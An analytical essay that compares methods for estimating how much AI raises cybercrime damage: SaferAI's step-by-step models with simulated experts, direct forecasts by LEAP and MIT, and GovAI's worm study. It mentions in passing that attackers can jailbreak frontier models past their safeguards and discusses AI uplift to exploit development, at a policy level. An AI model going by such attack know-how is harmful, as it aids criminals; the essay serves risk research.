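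The argument about friction is also weaker than it looks, because attackers who find that an AI model wastes their time can stop using it. Access to a model should therefore rarely leave them much worse off, since that would require them to be misled without noticing. This is least likely for the most capable states, and the simulated experts acknowledged that such attackers could limit the friction. I don't read the two falls as evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

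The ranges also narrowed in the data theft, password-stealing and denial-of-service scenarios, but increases in other factors hid the effect, so SaferAI has probably underestimated the uplift there too.

### Human and simulated experts on the same scenario

The small-business ransomware scenario is the only direct test of the simulated experts in SaferAI's report, because human experts estimated it too. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. The uplift in total risk was much larger with the human experts' estimates than with the simulated experts', in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

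Moderate disagreements about several factors can produce a gap of that size. The number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage per success all multiply, so a panel that puts each at half the human value gets a total one eighth as large. If each were 70% lower, the total would be about 1/37 as large.

One or two experts may also have raised the human mean considerably. Murray and colleagues report that it lay above the middle half of the distribution, so at least three quarters of the draws were below it. If eight of nine experts expected AI to triple the damage and one expected a hundredfold increase, the average would be nearly 14-fold, although none of them expected that figure. The simulated experts' estimates varied less, perhaps because five copies of one language model don't differ much even when they are assigned different specialist roles.

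Neither the human experts nor the simulated ones were fully consistent. One human expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, estimated a factor with AI at only a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same answer at all five benchmark levels. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task. The question rules this out, because the more capable model can also solve the easier task. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have detected mistakes in their difficulty ranking, and that the human experts may have given steadily rising answers only because they saw all the tasks together.

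Later work gives some support to the simulated experts, though less to their ranges. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the ransomware study with panels of five simulated experts, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report.) The panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities and differed most on open-ended counts, much as SaferAI's had. Lorenz and Fritz traced one systematic gap to an ambiguity in what the experts should take as given. Rewording the question closed the gap, so at least some of the disagreement between people and language models was about what the question meant rather than about the risk.

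Lorenz and Fritz also tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's benchmark result, showed the panel other agents' results and asked it to estimate the missing one. The two models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. However, across the panels and benchmarks, the panelists' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, which fits SaferAI's observation that simulated experts give narrow ranges. The test is much easier than estimating a criminal gang's success rate, which the panel can't infer from a table of similar results.

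SaferAI used simulated experts for the uplift in eight of its nine scenarios, so this comparison matters for nearly all its results. If the simulated experts underestimate quantities everywhere, the eight totals are too low by an unknown amount, because the gap could differ between kinds of attack. Comparing the eight scenarios with each other is safer than comparing any of them with the human estimates for the ninth. The human experts could be wrong instead. But knowing that the experts agreed on the probabilities would not much help a developer choose between two estimates of the same uplift that differ tenfold.

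### Which factors account for the uplift

SaferAI wants its models to show where additional risk comes from as well as how large it is. Dividing the uplift among the factors is difficult because they multiply, so each factor's share depends on the order in which they rise. In the invented example, three increases together added $72 million of damage. The increase in attempts adds $13.5 million if it comes first and $25.2 million if it comes last, because by then each additional attempt is more likely to succeed.

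The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain, deals with this by averaging over every possible order. Let f(S) be the result when the factors in the set S have their values with AI and all others have their baseline values. The Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)

where S contains the factors that changed before i.

Murray and colleagues use the logarithm of the total risk for f, which makes the calculation very easy. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so changing factor i from its baseline value Bᵢ to its value with AI, Uᵢ, always adds the same amount, whatever has changed before:

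φᵢ = ln(Uᵢ) − ln(Bᵢ) = ln(Uᵢ / Bᵢ)

They then divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values to get a percentage. The invented example gives the following shares.

| Invented figures | Increase | Logarithm of increase | Share of uplift | Damage avoided if only this increase is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per actor | × 1.25 | 0.223 | 26% | $25.2 million |
| Initial access | × 1.33 | 0.288 | 34% | $31.5 million |
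| Privilege escalation | × 1.40 | 0.336 | 40% | $36 million |
| All three | × 2.33 | 0.847 | 100% | $72 million |

The last column shows why a defender should be careful with these shares. Privilege escalation accounts for 40% of the uplift, but undoing that one increase would avoid half of the additional damage. The shares also don't measure the size of the uplift, because they add up to 100%, ignoring minus signs, whether AI raises the damage by 5% or tenfold.

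No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the same factor could be the main source of uplift in one scenario and have a negative share in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought attackers lacked the infrastructure for many more attempts and would risk attracting the police by making them. In the one scenario that both simulated experts and people estimated, the simulated experts gave lower quantities, so these results may understate the importance of the number of attackers and the damage per attack.

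SaferAI also looked at bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers are most likely to fail. It measures each step's "surprisal", the negative logarithm of the step's probability of success, as a share of the total for the whole attack. With the most likely baseline values for small-business ransomware, execution accounts for about 25% of the total, initial access for 19%, lateral movement for 16% and privilege escalation for 13%.

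According to SaferAI's analysis of the human experts' answers, privilege escalation is a bigger bottleneck than lateral movement without AI, but a smaller one with late-2025 AI. Much of the increase in attackers' success rate with late-2025 AI comes from better privilege escalation, and little comes from lateral movement. At saturation, the gains are more even. Initial access, previously the second-largest bottleneck, becomes less important, while privilege escalation and lateral movement become comparatively harder.

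The two steps start with similar chances of success, so the reversal is less striking than it sounds. At the most likely baseline values, lateral movement is already slightly harder, with a 65% chance of success against 70% for privilege escalation. SaferAI presumably gets the opposite order because its range for privilege escalation extends down to 25%, which lowers the average. Some of the difference in uplift may also come from the choice of benchmark. SaferAI matched only privilege escalation to BountyBench, and it may have placed late-2025 AI one level too high on that benchmark.

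SaferAI suggests that defenders could use such results to decide where to invest, either in the steps where attackers already struggle or in those where they rarely fail. In the formula, halving the success rate of any step halves the damage, whether the rate falls from 90% to 45% or from 50% to 25%. To choose between them, a defender would also need to know what each reduction costs, which the model doesn't include.

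### The case for numbers that others can check

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They defend the method by arguing that publishing detailed estimates lets other people find and correct mistakes. This defence doesn't depend on the current totals being right.

A reader who doubts the small-business baseline's 40% share of gangs that both steal and encrypt data, for example, can change that number and recalculate the total. That isn't possible when an expert gives only a total, such as $100 million a year. The step-by-step model can also show why experts' totals differ. If one expects many more gangs and the other expects the same gangs to succeed more often, they can look for evidence on the number of gangs and their success rate.

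SaferAI also wants to replace capability thresholds with limits on expected harm. It objects mainly that capability thresholds can't show whether safeguards are sufficient, because nobody has estimated the harm the safeguards should prevent. Suppose a regulator allowed an AI model to add at most $50 million a year to the damage in the invented example. Without safeguards, the model adds $72 million and fails. If safeguards stop three quarters of the gangs from using it, it adds only $18 million and passes, although it is as capable as before. SaferAI's models don't yet include the chance that attackers get past the safeguards. Murray and colleagues left it out because determined attackers could still get frontier models to ignore their safeguards ("jailbreak" them), but they say it would be easy to add as another factor.

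With such a limit, however, one doubtful assumption that doubles the dollar total could decide whether a model passes. The Frontier Model Forum prefers capability thresholds because it considers estimates of future harm too unreliable to enforce, and that objection therefore still applies to SaferAI's current results. The limit does at least show what a better estimate would have to achieve.

### Berkeley's proposal for cyber thresholds

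Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, reached similar conclusions about capability thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a review of the main AI developers' cyber thresholds. They criticize the vague wording, which the Frontier Model Forum also admits to, and object to treating a model as safe just below a cut-off and dangerous just above it. They also think developers focus too much on spectacular new attacks and may miss gradual improvements in common ones.

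A few companies have used numbers. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold reduction in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped it. xAI comes closest to setting a limit on harm. It defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

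Jackson and colleagues also criticise developers for comparing each new model with existing AI models rather than with a world without AI. Developers need the comparison with existing models to decide whether to release a new one. But if ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, each increase looks modest, yet the risk ends up 2.6 times as high. A baseline without AI, like SaferAI's, shows the cumulative increase.

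Like SaferAI, Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley propose Bayesian networks. SaferAI's network calculates only from benchmark levels to total damage, and Murray and colleagues say it can't be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one attack step is to have succeeded if another did. Jackson and colleagues want a network that can also be used to infer the probable causes of an observed attack, and that people update whenever new evidence comes in.

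One way to do this is to treat an expert's opinion as if it came from a small set of data. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of a certain kind of phishing email will succeed, and the modellers give this opinion the weight of ten cases, so it counts as three successes in ten. If researchers then observe 20 successes in 40 real cases, the combined estimate is 23 out of 50, or 46%. The estimate starts as the expert's opinion and depends on it less as researchers observe more cases.

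The group's worked example is a small network that links factors such as the AI model's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a phishing email. The evidence they collected for such a network includes an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated, AI-written phishing emails. The rate was about the same for emails written by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, an AI model detected 97% of phishing emails without any false alarms. A network that included only the click rates would make AI look much more dangerous than one that also included the detection rate.

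The phishing network is only an illustration, and it ends when an email is opened, so it does not estimate damage. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for converting test results into probabilities. SaferAI has tried one method, which is to ask experts to do the conversion. The Berkeley report therefore provides stronger evidence that capability thresholds have serious faults than that Bayesian networks can fix them. Even with a well-tested network, people would still have to decide how much risk is too much, which the group regards as a question for society rather than statistics.

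SaferAI and Berkeley researchers have since compared their approaches in a joint paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They note that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that there is no consensus on what it would be. They set out open questions, including how to validate such models, and deliberately leave them unresolved.

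### What nuclear safety does and doesn't show

SaferAI's main precedent is nuclear power. Until the mid-1970s, American regulators relied largely on the argument that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, and they needed probabilities to do that.

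The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first systematic estimate of accident risk in 1975, in a study known as WASH-1400. Its analysts used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences. The study drew fierce criticism, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. That same year, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had concluded that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the accident began with such events.

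SaferAI concludes that a model can be useful before its totals are reliable. By writing down their assumptions, the nuclear analysts gave critics something specific to correct, and the ranking of causes was informative even though the probabilities were disputed. Regulators later adopted numerical limits, including a target of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

Roger accepts that modelling has been valuable in nuclear safety but thinks it contributes much more there than in cyber, and doubts that multiplying SaferAI's risk factors together is very informative.

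Meltdowns are so rare that nobody can estimate their frequency by counting them. But pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data, and engineers know how the parts of a reactor depend on each other. A fault tree therefore combines things that people know fairly well into a total that they could hardly guess. In cybercrime, the total is often easier to observe than the parts. SaferAI had only indirect evidence for many of the parts, such as the number of attempts, and used Chainalysis's figure for total ransom payments to check them.

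This supports Roger's doubt about the baseline for familiar crimes such as ransomware. It is less persuasive for the damage a new AI model would add, since nobody can observe that total before release either. Step-by-step models and direct estimates of that added damage both rely on judgement, and the nuclear precedent can't show which method uses it better.

SaferAI's researchers have also qualified the nuclear analogy. Several of them co-wrote the workshop paper in which Jackson and colleagues say that analysts can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but can't do so for general-purpose AI used in open-ended settings. In the exchange with Roger, SaferAI agreed that the analogy doesn't hold for the risk of losing control of AI, where it is trying a more qualitative approach. But it considers cyber, though messy, still suitable for describing plausible routes to harm.

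*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a cyber panel can use decades of records on software flaws and breaches, while a panel on biological weapons mostly has to reason about attacks that have never happened. Cyber has more data to draw on than bioweapons but less than reactors. The nuclear industry also put far more effort into its estimates than anyone has yet put into AI. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a later American study of five nuclear plants involved several hundred experts over several years. SaferAI had nine experts for eight weeks on one scenario.

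Roger concedes that explicit reasoning helps with auditing, which narrows the disagreement. Experts who explain their direct estimates would provide part of what SaferAI values without letting a fixed formula determine the final estimate. SaferAI replies that a shared structure makes disagreements clearer than separate explanations do, because every expert has to estimate the same quantities. This works well when experts disagree about, say, the number of gangs, but not when an expert's main objection is that the formula omits something important, because the questionnaire has nowhere to record that objection.

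## The case for asking experts for the total directly

Roger's main argument for asking about the total is that an expert can then take account of anything that might change it, even if no one has put it into a formula. Roger thinks it matters most that an estimate captures all the "crucial considerations", those that could each change the answer massively. SaferAI's formula has terms for attackers, attempts, success rates and damage, so a consideration that fits none of these has no effect on the result, however good the experts' answers are.

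Attackers and defenders react to each other. AI may also make new kinds of attack possible, and governments or AI companies might intervene drastically if they saw losses heading for a very high level. Roger also mentions that defenders could use a widely available AI model to find flaws in their own software. Releasing the model might then improve security overall, or worsen it if defenders find more flaws than they can fix in time. Some of these considerations raise the total and others lower it, so SaferAI can't allow for them by adding a safety margin.

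An invented example shows how an omission can matter more than the experts' errors. Suppose a step-by-step model multiplies ten factors, and the experts' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the natural logarithm of each factor. The standard deviation for the logarithm of the total is then 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, so the modellers report a 90% range that extends a factor of about 4.8 in either direction from the central estimate. But the model also omits something that could, at 90% confidence, change the total by up to a factor of five in either direction. Including it would widen the range to a factor of about 9.4 in either direction.

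If better questions halved the experts' errors on all ten factors, the reported range would shrink from a factor of 4.8 to 2.2, while the full range would shrink only from 9.4 to 6. The reported range would then understate the uncertainty by more than before. But if the omission could change the total by only 20%, improving the ten answers would be the better use of time. Roger's case therefore depends on the omissions being large. Roger suspects that they are, and that most of the uncertainty is in the risk modelling.

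### Hidden disagreement

SaferAI sees an advantage in narrow questions because experts agree on them more easily. Roger thinks this is a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every factor but not about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine or what the factors leave out. Two experts might both expect ten ransomware gangs with the same success rate, while only one thinks AI will enable a kind of attack that the scenario doesn't include. They would answer the questionnaire identically. SaferAI would then calculate a total with a formula that one of them rejects, and the range around that total wouldn't reflect their disagreement.

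Roger considers three options: formal elicitation on the total, narrow elicitation with a risk model, or an informal estimate by one capable group. SaferAI's research improves narrow elicitation, but Roger expects little of it to carry over to broad questions, which may be difficult in quite different ways. Kryś objected that if the narrow answers combine badly, the fault is in the risk model, which has little to do with how one questions experts. That is true, but Roger's worry remains, because better questioning can't reduce the error much if the risk model causes most of it.

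Roger does want better data on narrow questions, as long as someone then uses it to judge the total. An expert might start from SaferAI's estimate of $102 million a year for small-business ransomware, double it because the assumed share of gangs that steal data looks too low, and then adjust it again for factors the formula leaves out. The result would be harder to reproduce than SaferAI's, though the expert could explain each change.

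The weakness of this approach is that an expert who is free to consider everything may still overlook something important or give it the wrong weight. After reading two books about wartime decisions, Roger wrote that safety decisions during very rapid AI progress will probably look more like decisions in war than like risk assessments for nuclear power plants, because the systems are complex, there are adversaries and no safe option is within reach. The wartime planners in those books often misjudged the whole outcome. In the Second World War, they greatly overestimated the damage from small amounts of targeted bombing. American admirals took months to recognize the value of convoys, even though ships in convoys lost 4% of their tonnage to submarines, compared with 20% for ships sailing alone.

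The convoy figures are the kind of narrow data that Roger would give to the person making the overall judgement. The admirals' mistake shows that this person can fail to use them. Roger attributes the wartime failures to complex dynamics, poor data, organisational dysfunction and motivated reasoning, and asking experts for a total doesn't remove any of these.

### How to take a direct estimate

To turn Roger's sketch into a usable question, the organisers must first define the outcome precisely enough that everyone could later agree on what happened. Forecasting sites do this by naming in advance the source that will settle the question. In 2022, for example, Good Judgment Open ran a question that the FBI's next annual report on internet crime would settle. The final combined forecast from 35 forecasters gave an 81% chance to "Yes", the correct answer.

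When the total is an amount of money, the organisers need more than one number from each expert. They can ask for quantiles, which are the losses that the expert thinks the true figure has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% chance of staying below. Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* show why the outer quantiles matter. One forecaster gave a median of 350 attacks but didn't rule out much faster growth because of AI, or stagnation if criminals moved to other methods. Two forecasters said the upper tail of their distribution was fatter than the lower one, which their medians alone couldn't show.

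The other way is to fix several ranges of damage and ask the expert to divide 100 percentage points among them. The organisers can then calculate a mean by choosing a typical value for each range.

| Invented annual damage | Expert's probability | Typical value | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 50% | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $1–10 billion | 35% | $4 billion | $1.4 billion |
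| $10–100 billion | 13% | $40 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Over $100 billion | 2% | $200 billion | $4 billion |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **$10.85 billion** |

This expert's median is $1 billion, but the mean is nearly eleven times as high. The last row contributes over a third of the mean, and its typical value is little more than a guess because the range has no upper limit. If that value were $1 trillion instead of $200 billion, the mean would be about $27 billion. A panel that cares about expected damage should therefore also ask how bad the worst cases would be.

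To estimate uplift, the organisers ask experts to forecast the same outcome under two or more scenarios, such as with and without the release of an AI model. They should also ask for written reasons, which show whether an expert has considered factors that a formula might leave out.

How the experts' answers are combined matters to Roger's case. If five experts expect losses of $1, $2, $3, $5 and $100 billion, their median is $3 billion and their mean is $22.2 billion. The median limits the effect of one careless answer. But if the fifth expert is the only one who has noticed a crucial consideration, the median discards that insight, which is what Roger hopes to gain by asking about the total. A second round, held after the experts have read one another's reasons, gives the other four a chance to change their minds.

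The organisers should publish the spread as well as the median, because the median leaves out both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), a survey series run by the Forecasting Research Institute, each of these accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts.

### LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses

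In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, LEAP's organisers asked the panel to forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims would report to the FBI if AI progressed slowly through 2030, and if it progressed rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the following median forecasts from the panel's AI experts.

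| Losses reported to the FBI | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 1.24 |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 1.43 |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.52 |

Reported losses grew by about 27% a year, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that rate, they would reach about $86 billion in 2031. The median expert's forecast is lower even for rapid AI progress, with average growth of about 22% a year. We can't tell from the medians alone whether the experts expect defences to improve or simply doubt that the recent rise will last.

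Assuming rapid AI progress changes experts' beliefs about the present as well as the future, so the $24 billion gap in 2031 isn't a measure of the damage that rapid progress would cause. The medians already differ by $6 billion for 2026, although the AI of 2030 can't cause losses in 2026. An expert who assumes that AI will be extremely capable by 2030 will probably also assume that it is already improving quickly in 2026 and that attackers are benefiting. The Forecasting Research Institute presents such comparisons as only a partial way of identifying the risk that rapid progress adds.

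For the rapid scenario, the experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses in 2031 would be $93 billion or more. If their uncertainty is roughly lognormal, this figure and the median of $70 billion are enough to estimate the rest of the distribution:

σ = ln(93/70) / 0.674 ≈ 0.42

The mean is then $70 billion × exp(0.42²/2), or about $76 billion, and losses have a one-in-20 chance of exceeding about $140 billion. If disagreement between experts adds as much variation here as it did in LEAP's earlier forecasts, σ for the whole panel is √2 times as large, and the $140 billion figure rises to about $187 billion.

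Even so, a typical expert's mean is only 9% above the median, whereas the mean was 2.7 times the median for the first invented expert in the opening section. The gap is probably smaller here because the FBI's total is made up of many small losses. Morris reports in *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025* that the 2025 total came from just over a million complaints, and that a small set of fraud types accounted for most of it. The average loss was about $21,000 per complaint. Such a total can grow a great deal, but it rarely jumps the way losses from a single huge attack would.

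In their written reasons, many experts also pointed to fraud, naming AI-enabled deception such as deepfakes and personalised messages as a main driver of future losses. Those who forecast high losses argued that AI gives attackers the advantage because old computer systems and human behaviour remain easy to exploit. The FBI still attributes only a small share of losses to AI. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) puts the AI-related losses at $893 million, about 4% of the total, and treats this as a minimum.

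LEAP's question is precise and easy to check, but it covers only part of what a developer would want to know. The ability to break into hardened networks, which AISI tested in the Astra models, has little to do with the ability to persuade someone to pay a false invoice. If a state stole a defence contractor's designs, the FBI's total would hardly change.

### MIT's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks

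The MIT Delphi study covers the catastrophes that hardly show up in the FBI's figure, but it defines the outcome much more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

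The experts on average gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, their average estimate fell to 12%.

Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The category includes malware, but also autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Some of the cyber risk is in another category, "dangerous capabilities", which includes offensive hacking and received 21.5%. The researchers warn that the categories overlap and that nobody should combine their probabilities into one figure (GlobeNewswire, 2026), so there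 is no way to work out a probability for cyberattacks alone.

It is also unclear what a typical expert thought, because 21% is a mean. If four fifths of the experts had said 5% and the rest 85%, the mean would be 21%, though no expert had given an answer near it. The real answers were surely less extreme, but the experts did disagree sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The confidence interval measures how much the mean might change with a different sample of experts, not the range of their opinions or how likely they are to be right. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

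A developer also can't convert the 21% into expected damage. A catastrophe could qualify because of deaths or lost freedoms without costing $100 billion, so multiplying the two figures to get $21 billion over five years would be wrong. The scale also has a gap, so an expert who thought that cyberattacks would most likely cost $50 billion had no matching level to choose. After a pilot study showed that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year, the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophic losses to $100 billion but left the upper limit of the level below it at $10 billion.

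### Whether the two panels agree

The two panels' headline figures measure mostly different things. Fraud makes up most of the FBI's total, while MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists fraud and scams separately from weapons and cyberattacks. The lognormal estimate above implies about a 20% chance that losses reported to the FBI will exceed $100 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. This is very close to MIT's 21% only by coincidence, since the FBI figure covers a single year of mostly ordinary fraud and MIT's covers a catastrophe.

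In another LEAP question, which allows a better comparison, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% for the experts, 70% for the superforecasters and 35% for the general public. The experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

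Both of these groups gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't make clear whether that figure assumes an event happens by 2050. If the figure does assume this, the experts' overall chance for 2031 is about 16% (0.62 × 0.25).

If both panels were equally pessimistic, LEAP's event should have a much higher probability than MIT's catastrophe. It requires only 50 deaths instead of a million, it can come from any use of AI, and the forecast period is slightly longer. Yet its probability of 16% or 25% is about the same as MIT's 21% for one category of risk. MIT's experts therefore seem to have been more pessimistic, although differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. MIT's definition includes intangible harms and doesn't require a single event. An expert who adds up five years of AI-enabled attacks will reach $100 billion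 more easily than one who imagines a single disaster. MIT also reports means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while LEAP reports medians.

The choice of experts may matter too. MIT recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and had them rate only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried and that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. But LEAP's superforecasters were slightly more worried than its experts about an AI-driven event by 2050.

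The estimate depends heavily on the threshold. When LEAP asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030 with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. The 21% and the 0.08% could both appear in headlines about the risk of AI catastrophe without contradicting each other.

### Different scenarios and unexplained totals

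MIT's study supports one of SaferAI's replies to Roger. Kryś reported that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently, and worried that a broad question would lead them to imagine different scenarios without anyone noticing. In the MIT study, Saeri and colleagues say that experts who chose the same level of harm may have had different kinds of harm in mind. The experts may also have imagined different policies when they estimated the effect of "pragmatic" measures. The researchers deliberately kept the description of these measures short because a more specific one, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored the answers.

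Kryś's worry covers two problems, and only one is a fault in the question. If one expert counts only the stolen money and another also counts recovery costs, they are answering different questions, and the organisers should have defined the loss better. LEAP avoids most of this by using the FBI's total. But experts who disagree about whether the losses will come from ransomware or fraud are disagreeing about the future, and a good estimate should reflect that. Kryś acknowledged that averaging over the experts' different assumptions might even be an advantage, had no good counterargument, and said SaferAI hadn't tested it.

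Roger proposes asking about one particular AI model, which neither LEAP nor MIT did. LEAP's format could be adapted by asking for losses in 2027 if the developer releases its new model to everyone, and if it sells the model only to vetted customers. An expert might answer $31 billion and $30 billion, with a range from $25 billion to $40 billion around each. The $1 billion difference matters to the developer, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about either total. The organisers would do better to ask each expert for the difference, or to choose a narrower outcome such as ransomware losses. SaferAI's whole baseline for small-business ransomware equals about 0.5% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, so even tripling it would barely change that total. GovAI's study of computer worms also used direct estimates, but of a much narrower outcome.

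SaferAI's other reply is that a total alone doesn't explain where the risk comes from. A developer who learns that a release would add $1 billion a year in damage still doesn't know which safeguard would reduce it most. Kryś accepts that one could ask the experts what drives their totals. Experts in LEAP identified deception as a main driver in their written reasons, but they didn't divide the $70 billion between deception and other causes.

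Asking experts about additional scenarios can provide some of the missing numbers, such as how much a set of measures might help. MIT's experts lowered their estimate from 21% to 12% when they assumed pragmatic measures. Comparing ten safeguards one at a time would require at least eleven estimates from each expert, one without any safeguards and one for each safeguard. Covering every combination would require 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A step-by-step model can calculate all of these from one set of answers about the individual safeguards, provided its formula correctly describes how they work together.

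## A study that used both methods: AI-enabled computer worms

In GovAI's study *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, John Halstead and Luca Righetti estimate how much more damage worms would do if AI made the hardest part of writing one much easier. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Halstead and Righetti built a step-by-step model and asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate most of its risk factors. They also asked the same group about the total, which allowed a comparison that SaferAI had lacked the time and money to make.

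Halstead and Righetti want both methods because each makes up for a weakness of the other. Like Roger, they value direct estimates because the risk model may be wrong. For example, if experts' totals are consistently higher than the model's, the experts may think its formula leaves something out. A direct question is also easier to put to many people, since they have only one quantity to estimate and less background to read. Like SaferAI, they value a step-by-step model because it shows what people disagree about, and also where an experiment would help most. They add, more cautiously, that the factors may be easier to estimate than the total. Deciding what to do when the two methods disagree, as they did in this study, is harder.

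### The scenario

The study covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers. The two main precedents are from 2017. North Korea released WannaCry, apparently to raise money, and Russia released NotPetya to damage Ukraine. Both worms relied on exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to take control of a computer. The US National Security Agency had developed these exploits, and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked them a month or two earlier.

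Halstead and Righetti call such code an "elite exploit". It needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code remotely with an administrator's rights or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems. They argue that getting an elite exploit is the main obstacle to creating a damaging worm. Between 1998 and 2005, amateurs regularly released worms that spread to huge numbers of computers, until better security made such attacks too difficult for them. In the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, the only major worms since 2009 are the two that followed the leak. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, and they would be unlikely to pay that much if lone hackers could write one.

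The leak also provides some evidence against this view. For a month or two, anyone could download the exploits while many computers were still unpatched, yet no lone hacker released a worm as damaging as WannaCry. Even the state hackers who wrote WannaCry made numerous errors, so the rest of the work is evidently not trivial.

Respondents had to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. These hackers are at RAND's level OC2, which covers professionals who might spend several weeks and up to $10,000 on an operation. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. The baseline is a world in which AI stops improving, rather than one without AI.

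Unlike SaferAI's questions, this one describes what people can do with the AI model, so respondents don't have to work that out from a benchmark score. The developer has to find it out instead, and a three-month trial with hackers working full-time would seriously disrupt most release schedules. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, had already tried to convert capability tests into risk estimates for biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the same subject, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked about two capability levels: AI enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The worm study has only one level, so a developer whose trial gave 5% would have to guess how far to scale the answer down.

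Worms are only one part of total cyber risk. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists a separate report, also from July 2026, on attacks that could cause a catastrophic blackout in the United States.

### Two waves of a small survey

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 on average. Respondents received a 16-page draft of the report without the authors' own estimates, because those might have influenced their answers.

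In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts estimated the model's risk factors over three months and answered the direct questions about 2026. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, also had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. They estimated the risk factors over 12 months and were not asked the direct questions.

### A model with few parameters

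The risk model divides attackers into five classes according to the most demanding operation they can carry out, from OC1 to OC5, and counts each state as one actor. For each class i, it has a capability Cᵢ, the probability that an actor in the class could produce a data-damaging worm within a year, and a willingness Wᵢ, the probability that at least one actor in the class would release such a worm if able to. The yearly probability of an attack from that class is

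pᵢ = Cᵢ × Wᵢ

and the expected annual damage from the first major worm is

(1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)) × D

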